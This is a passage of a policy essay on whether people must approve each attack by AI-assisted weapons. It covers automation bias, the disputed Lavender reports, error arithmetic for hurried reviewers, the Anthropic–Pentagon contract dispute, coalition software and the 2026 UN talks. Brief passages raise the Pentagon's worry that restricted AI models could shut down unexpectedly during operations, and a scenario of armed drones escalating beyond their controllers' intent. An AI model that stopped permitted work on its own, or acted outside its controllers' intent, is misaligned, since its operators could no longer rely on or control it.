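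People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Together with the Patriot cases, this suggests that a force should train its operators in when to doubt the software, since a general habit of either trusting or distrusting it would have failed in some of these cases.

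### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that operators approved the system's recommendations after about 20 seconds. Project Ploughshares notes that the human check was reportedly limited to confirming that the person was male. According to Keating, the magazine reported that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

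The army confirmed that Lavender exists but rejected most of the other claims about it. According to The Cove's summary of its statements, the army called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It also called the published figures "baseless in fact".

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

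Outsiders cannot easily verify either version, since one comes from anonymous officers and the other from an army defending its conduct. But the length of the check matters less than what it could detect. Confirming that a target is male might catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas, however long it took.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did exercise judgement, but about how many mistakes to tolerate rather than about any particular man. A commander makes that decision by accepting every recommendation above a certain confidence level. Even though a person approves each strike, the commander's position resembles that of someone who launches the searching drone.

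### What fast approval adds up to

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong, which is the disputed error rate for Lavender. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target finishes in about 33 minutes. If the reviewer catches half the mistakes and rejects no correct targets, 95 attacks go ahead and 5 of them are wrong, compared with 10 if every recommendation were followed.

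| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Attacks approved | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Half | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |

The hurried reviewer is worth having, because five wrong attacks are better than ten. But a human was in the loop for all 95 attacks in the middle row and all 100 in the top row. All three rows would satisfy a rule that only requires approval.

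Speed also increases the number of attacks, including mistaken ones. If a staff produces 20 targets a day and wrongly approves one of them, then with software that produces 100 a day it would wrongly approve five, assuming the same error rate and quality of checking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the targeting software Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had over 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. That could leave far fewer people to notice a mistake.

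The limited evidence from actual campaigns gives no grounds for assuming that AI makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in targeting reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but this does not prove that the software caused the increase, since the war could have changed in other ways at the same time.

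The time available to check each target depends partly on how many reviewers a force chooses to assign. At three minutes each, 100 recommendations take one reviewer five hours, but ten reviewers can finish them in half an hour.

### Ninety seconds in a coalition headquarters

The Cove's article on AI targeting casts the reader as an Australian commander. At 2.47 in the morning, a partner country's software recommends a target, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, improvises a question to the partner's staff, and approves the strike. It goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

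The 90-second figure comes from a companion essay, The Cove's *The 90-Second War*, which took it from analysts' projections rather than measurements and acknowledges in an endnote that the Pentagon has not validated it. The essay also calculates that reviewers had under 48 seconds per target at the start of the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran. That number matches 12 hours divided by about 900 strikes, a calculation that assumes one person reviewed every target in turn. Twenty people working in parallel would have had 16 minutes per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets days earlier.

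The scenario is still realistic enough to show how human control can become nominal without anyone behaving badly. If the software's 94% confidence score is accurate, about six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong. But the commander cannot tell from the score alone whether the software is 94% sure that the object is a truck, that it is the truck on the list, or that its passengers are fighters.

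Australia has no published standard for this moment, so the article offers five procedures that units could try out:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before approving.
- Staff tag recommendations that rest on doubtful data, for example because a partner supplied it or someone recently updated the model.
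- A second officer must also approve a strike above a set threshold, such as a certain level of expected civilian harm.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".
- The unit keeps a record of each AI-derived strike and reviews it afterwards.

The legal officer's question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable, because only it directly requires a source other than the software. It would have been the right question about the Chinese ship. But asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, including the answer. The tag is weaker because it does not stop the strike, and in this scenario it would apply to every recommendation from the partner, so staff might soon ignore it. The review afterwards can only help with later targets.

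The legal officer's last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. If the commander can name something important, he or she arguably should not approve the strike yet. With a human in the loop, no strike takes place if the 90 seconds run out. That may matter little if the target is a supply truck that will be on the road again tomorrow, but a great deal if it is a missile launcher about to fire. The article ends with a reminder that officers can say no. A written rule against penalising officers who run out of time would make that easier to believe.

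### Training, interfaces and second reviewers

Defenders of human approval can reply that all this describes bad checking, which armed forces know how to improve. Kahn argues that armed forces may even be better placed than companies to improve it, because they can test systems thoroughly, drill their people and order them to follow procedures. The evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others.

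The most encouraging result for training is that the cadets made fewer than half as many automation-bias errors as the public. But the West Point study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right against the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But knowledge of AI did not predict who made errors, so the lessons about AI may not be the reason the cadets made fewer. Motivation, selection or general military training could also explain the difference. The earlier nine-country survey suggests that a short introductory course might move people from the cautious beginners to the group that relied on AI most.

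Interface changes meant to improve an operator's judgement can weaken it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study in which explanations of the AI's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. For the approval drone, that might mean showing the operator the video and asking them to classify the vehicle before they see the software's classification.

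An interface also determines which facts a reviewer can check. In its journal's special issue on military AI, the Australian Army Research Centre warns that AI may alter the "choice architecture" of military decisions, including which options people see and how fast they must choose. One missing detail may have mattered in the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the Iran war. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, although the software's exact role is still in question. A reviewer who saw only coordinates and a label could not have known that the information was old. Displaying the date it was last confirmed beside the target might have prompted someone to look again.

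Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since modified the system to re-check the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That could reduce bad recommendations, but it does not improve the person's own checking. Bode proposes that operators be able to compare the software's output with other sources, challenge it, and contact the people who designed and tested it. She also proposes that known risks be recorded in writing and passed along the chain of command. Her proposals come from a project with practitioners and other stakeholders, and she does not present them as experimental results.

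Of the remedies here, adding a second reviewer is the easiest to understand but has the least evidence behind it. The Cove proposes it without reporting a trial. In the earlier calculation, the first reviewer let 5 wrong targets through. A second who caught half of those would cut the number to 2 or 3 and would take about 32 more minutes. But this works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both look at the same blurred image with the same label, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, and all 5 attacks would go ahead with both reviewers' approval.

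Two reviewers may also check less carefully because each knows the other is there. Sanders saw this danger in spreading control across many stages. A unit could make the second check independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer and giving the second reviewer a different source, such as a live camera instead of the stored image. It could then plant the same false targets in both queues during an exercise and count how many got past both reviewers.

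## Arguments for keeping or relaxing the requirement

If people check poorly before approving attacks, a government could either improve human approval or rely on it less. The choice depends on what the government wants approval to achieve and on where the weapon will be used, because an argument that is convincing for a crowded street may be weak for an empty stretch of sea.

### Someone to answer for the attack

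The Australian Human Rights Commission fears a "responsibility vacuum" because it assumes that some person must answer for an unlawful killing. An officer who approved the attack would bear that responsibility.

Two lawyers dispute this. Rain Liivoja told the Australian inquiry that the state would remain responsible even if no individual were criminally liable. Leah West told Reevely that commanders who let AI run an attack are as responsible for it as they are for a strike they authorise on information they know is flimsy.

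These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of responsibility. If a drone searching for targets kills a family at a bus stop, Australia may owe compensation as a state and the commander may face discipline for launching the drone carelessly, but a war-crimes conviction usually requires more than carelessness. The gap in responsibility is therefore real but narrow, and is mainly a lack of criminal liability for deaths that nobody intended or foresaw.

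Requiring human approval helps close the accountability gap only if the approver learns something about the target. An officer who approves an attack after seeing children on the screen has the knowledge that a criminal court would look for. If the screen shows only a box marked "hostile", the officer lacks that knowledge and may be blamed for an error that was impossible to catch.

Good records could partly serve the same purpose. Glen Schafer, who used to run an Australian research centre on trusted autonomous systems, told Powell that nobody can put a machine on trial, but that designers can make it "discoverable", with a record of every data point and decision. Such a log might prove that a commander ignored a warning about the bus stop, but it could not prove intent if there was none.

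Accountability is therefore a better reason to make a named person responsible for each weapon, as Australia already does, than to require someone to approve every attack.

### Civilians and proportionality

An attack is lawful only if someone has judged who is near the target and whether the military gain justifies the expected harm. If current software can't make these judgments reliably, a person has to make them. West told Reevely that the real worry is attacks "in areas populated by civilians", and that current systems are not ready for that complexity. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares adds that commercial AI companies have no better version of their products for military use. A language model that produces confident-sounding falsehoods in office work will also produce them in a military headquarters.

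This argument for human approval depends on current software performing worse than trained officers, which may change. If a system consistently outperformed them in fair tests, the argument would no longer support the requirement. The Human Rights Commission's argument would still apply, because the commission holds that AI cannot understand the value of a human life, however accurate it becomes.

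One answer to the commission is that a commander can do the weighing before launch. The commander might set the drone not to attack if it detects any civilian within 50 metres, so the software only takes measurements and applies a person's decision about what matters. But the commander can't anticipate everything. For example, a troop carrier loses much of its military value if the soldiers climb out and surrender while the drone is on its way.

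West is much less worried about places with no civilians. She said of the front in Ukraine that "there's nothing but military objectives out there", and asked whether a human in the loop matters. It can still matter there, because the law also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers. Her point is stronger when the target is a missile approaching a ship.

People also misidentify targets. In 2020, Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 after mistaking the airliner for a missile. A fair test would therefore compare software with the officers who would otherwise make the decision, under the same pressure and with the same information.

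### A pause in a crisis

Marijan also worries that AI systems on opposing sides will respond to each other in ways their controllers do not understand or cannot control. She cites the South China Sea as one place where this could lead to escalation.

Suppose two rival states patrol a strait with armed drones programmed to fire on anything that locks a targeting radar onto them. One drone's radar accidentally locks onto a rival drone, which fires, and more drones on both sides respond. The two governments are now in a battle that neither ordered, though every drone worked as programmed. If the targeted drone had needed an officer's approval to fire, the officer could have treated the lock as an accident and let it pass.

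The side that waits for a human decision may lose several drones, but that is a small loss compared with a war. An angry officer can also escalate, but unlike the software, which can only run its program, an officer can call a superior or the other side.

This argument applies to attacks on uncrewed targets, which the arguments about civilians mostly do not cover. It is most persuasive before a war, when a pause can still prevent one. Canada's rule may not cover such cases, since shooting down a drone over open water is arguably not lethal force.

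### Combat at machine speed

Daniel Araya, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, told Reevely that AI is "too fast, too efficient and too strategic to allow humans to mediate warfighting". The reasoning is that a force that waits for human approval attacks later than one that does not and so loses battles, and that no army will keep a rule that makes it lose. Araya considers autonomous weapons inevitable because neither China nor the United States is likely to stop. But he also thinks AI-controlled weapons might be more dangerous than nuclear ones, and he wants Canada to mediate talks on limiting them.

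The cost of waiting depends on how long everything else takes. The table assumes that a person needs 30 seconds to approve an attack.

| Time for all the other steps | Total with approval | Share of the time spent on approval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes 30 seconds | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 30 seconds | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 1 minute | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 35 seconds | 86% |

As software speeds up the other steps, the person looks increasingly like the bottleneck, despite being no slower than before. This helps explain why pressure to relax the requirement grows even without new evidence against it.

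But a delay matters only if something changes during it. A parked supply truck will still be there in 30 seconds. If 60 attack drones arrive within a minute, though, one operator who needs five seconds per target could approve shots at only 12 of them. Araya's argument is strongest for this kind of defence, where the targets have nobody aboard, and it does not show that an attack on a truck full of people is too urgent to wait for approval.

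### Weapons that lose their link

Deane-Peter Baker, the ethics professor, objects that approval needs a reliable link, and that anyone who has one could steer the weapon remotely. Jamming, which he did not mention, makes his objection more serious. If a weapon must not attack without a link, an enemy that can cut the link has an easy defence.

Armed forces can avoid part of this problem. Both sides in Ukraine use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. An operator can also choose a fixed target before launch, or mark a moving one and let terminal guidance steer the drone the rest of the way. However, a cable can snag and limits the drone's range, and terminal guidance helps only if the operator found the target before the link failed.

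The requirement therefore makes it harder to attack mobile targets deep inside a jammed area. If jamming stopped 30 drones out of 100 before their operators had selected a target, the rule would prevent up to 30 attacks. A commander might still attack some of those targets with artillery or crewed aircraft. Whether drones that search for targets on their own should attack the rest depends on who else is there, since a city is likely to have many more civilians than a wood full of enemy artillery.

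Baker also told Powell that nobody really understands whether a human in the loop would have a meaningful effect on outcomes, given automation bias. This should make both sides less confident, since even the West Point experiment was very different from a real strike. Baker thinks the commander or operator decides what is ethically appropriate, and the important thing is a tool that can act in accordance with that decision. On his view, a weapon that behaves predictably could be preferable to an erratic one even if only the erratic one requires human approval.

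### Enemies that ignore the rule

Russia already appears to use drones that pick their own targets. If a force that keeps a human in the loop will lose to one that does not, Canada should drop its rule before it has to fight such an enemy.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia gives fair support to the first part of this argument. The second part is less well supported, and the strike is poor evidence for it, because killing civilians at a petrol station does not show that such drones win battles. An enemy that ignores civilians gains some freedom of action, but Canada could not lawfully do the same, because a state must meet its duties to civilians even when its opponent does not.

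The laws of war do not specifically require a human in the loop, so Canada could relax its policy and still obey the law. The useful comparison is therefore between lawful attacks with human approval and lawful attacks without it. In a dogfight between uncrewed jets under heavy jamming, the side that needs approval might well lose. In a week-long effort to cut a supply route, the difference might be small. The argument that adversaries will not comply supports relaxing the rule for the dogfight but has little relevance to the supply route.

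### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

The humanitarian argument against the requirement begins with human weaknesses. Frightened soldiers shoot early to protect themselves, tired ones miss things, and angry ones take revenge. A drone has no life to protect and can wait for a clearer view. If software eventually made fewer mistakes than officers do, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths.

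West partly agrees. She told Reevely that people she knows in the Canadian forces want AI tools to help them fight more efficiently, which "means less innocent people dying". Reevely adds that military AI tools in 2026 can't necessarily deliver this.

A lower error rate can also come with many more attacks. Marijan says the Israeli forces went from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day. If 10% of targets were wrong at the old pace and only 1% at the new one, the number of wrong targets would rise from 10 a year to 365. These error rates are invented, and people still approved the Israeli targets, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose main effect is to speed up targeting.

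Designers can get much of the humanitarian benefit of autonomy without giving up human approval. A human-in-the-loop rule prevents software from starting an attack alone but still allows it to cancel one. A drone could automatically break off a strike if it detected an ambulance, even after an operator had approved the attack. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on troop carriers, so operators would probably want a way to override the cancellation, which some would use wrongly.

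### Approval by target, place and duration

The main reason for a middle position is that the arguments on both sides depend heavily on circumstances. On this view, a person should approve each attack where a mistake could easily kill someone the law protects, and a supervisor or strict limits set in advance should be enough elsewhere. The ICRC similarly proposes limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, where, and for how long.

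One version might look like this:

| Target | Place | How long the weapon may act alone | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone with nobody aboard | Open sea | While the threat lasts | A supervisor who can stop the weapon |
| Warship | Water that staff have checked for merchant ships | Until that check goes out of date | A commander approves the area and type of ship |
| Tank | Empty desert under observation | A few minutes | A commander approves the area, and an operator can abort |
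| Any vehicle | Town or busy road | Not at all before an operator selects it | An operator approves each attack |
| People on foot | Anywhere | Not at all | An operator approves each attack |

Such a scheme would allow a ship's defence gun and forbid a drone that searches for targets over a town. Opponents can reply that exceptions grow. A commander under pressure may call a village empty because it was empty last week. A rule that always requires a human in the loop is also easier to teach to a 20-year-old operator than a table of cases, and easier for an outsider to check.

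Requiring human approval for anything not on a list of exceptions would meet some of this criticism. Officials would write the list before a war, when nobody is desperate. Time limits would also help, because engineers can build them into the software. A drone set to switch off after four minutes would do so regardless of anyone's judgement about the village. To adopt this approach, Canada would add exceptions to "always", and Australia would add minimum requirements to "appropriate".

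### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Canada and Australia would find any such rule easier to keep if the United States kept one too. American policy never required a human in the loop, but under President Biden the United States led other countries towards limits on military AI, including through a 2023 declaration that Canada signed. The US directive on autonomous weapons still seems to apply, but the Pentagon's priorities have changed. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a report in The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

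The sharpest conflict has been with a supplier, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

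Anthropic's stated reason is the same one West gives for towns, that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon worried instead that AI would be too restricted. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

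Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation 2–1. The majority held that the law on supply chain risks "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Both rulings remained in effect, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as considering further review.

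The ruling does not prevent an allied government from requiring human approval. The dispute was over whether a company may set that limit for its customer. But Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Canada and Australia therefore cannot count on American suppliers to build in a limit the Pentagon does not want. They would have to write it into their own contracts, and perhaps pay for a separate version.

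Under "any lawful use", much also depends on how a government interprets the law. West generally trusts American commanders to follow the law, but she told Reevely that the second bombing of an alleged drug-smuggling boat off Venezuela in September 2025, which killed survivors of the first attack, was a "very blatant violation".

### Shared systems in NATO and AUKUS

Allies have long fought together under different rules. In coalition air campaigns, each country usually posts an officer, known as the red card holder, who can keep its aircraft out of any strike. The treaty banning cluster munitions, which Canada and Australia have joined and the United States has not, expressly allows members to take part in military operations with non-members. A stricter national rule is therefore workable, though allies may have to take on some of the tasks.

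Shared software makes it harder for Canada to control how its weapons are used in a coalition. NATO bought a version of the American targeting system Maven in 2025. If Maven ranks targets at a NATO headquarters and a Canadian officer approves one for a Canadian jet, the rule is satisfied. But if a future version also assigned each target to the nearest suitable weapon and sent the order within five seconds, Canada's red card holder, the officer who can refuse a coalition task on its behalf, would have no time to object. Canada would then need the software to list every Canadian weapon as unavailable until a Canadian had approved the attack.

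A shared strike payload for the three AUKUS countries' uncrewed submarines would probably arrive with common software and default settings. If those settings let it attack without human approval, Australia's Accountable Officer would need to be able to find, test and change them. That would require access to technical data that a partner may prefer to keep secret. Without that access, Australia could be left with the default control model, even if its policy was to choose its own.

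### The UN talks after November 2026

An international rule would spare Canada and Australia from acting alone. Supporters of a treaty mostly want two tiers, one banning some autonomous weapons and the other regulating the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. It would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of other autonomous attacks, and require supervision by someone able to intervene. The UN expert group has worked with a narrower ban, on weapons that nobody could use in line with the existing laws of war.

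Neither version would require a person to approve every attack. With suitable limits, a drone could lawfully search for and attack tanks in a desert. Canada's rule would remain stricter than international law even if such a treaty took effect.

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In October 2026, seven countries, with no major military power leading them, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

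The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the wording is detailed. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase that summarised the two tiers. By 3.30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

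The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether to make it binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, since the group now has a deadline and a text to produce, but Russia and the United States can still block a binding result in 2028, as they did in 2026.

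Counts of the countries that support a treaty vary because they measure different things. Campaigners list 130 countries that have signalled support for one. At the conference, they counted 98 that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which does not have to be binding.

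### Where Canada and Australia stand

The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the five votes against that resolution, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Canada and Australia therefore did not join the United States in opposing it, though it is unclear whether they voted in favour, were among the nine countries that abstained, or did not vote. Because of the resolution's wording, a yes vote would not have committed either country to binding rules.

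Australia is more clearly reluctant to accept a new binding instrument. It did not join the September 2025 statement by 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the UN group's draft text. Powell lists Australia with Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose one because they consider existing law sufficient. Australia could still honour Penny Wong's words about life-and-death decisions through its own policy, but its March 2026 policy does not include them.

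Canada's position has been less clear. Martin describes a "studied ambiguity", in which Canada has voiced support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding obligations. Canada is therefore unlikely to have joined the 42 states, a group that had grown to more than 70 by March 2026. It has still done substantive work in the expert group, with papers on algorithmic bias and on how to base regulation on the laws of war. Martin argues that the draft text closely matches what Canada already says it wants, so supporting it would require few concessions. A treaty would also give Canada a better answer to allies who find its rule inconvenient.

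Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Canada did this with landmines. After talks under the same convention produced only weak limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa, and they signed a ban in December 1997. Australia joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban held among its members for more than 25 years, until several of Russia's neighbours decided that staying in it was too dangerous. One of them, Latvia, left in December 2025, so the Canadian brigade there now serves beside an army that may use a weapon Canada has given up.
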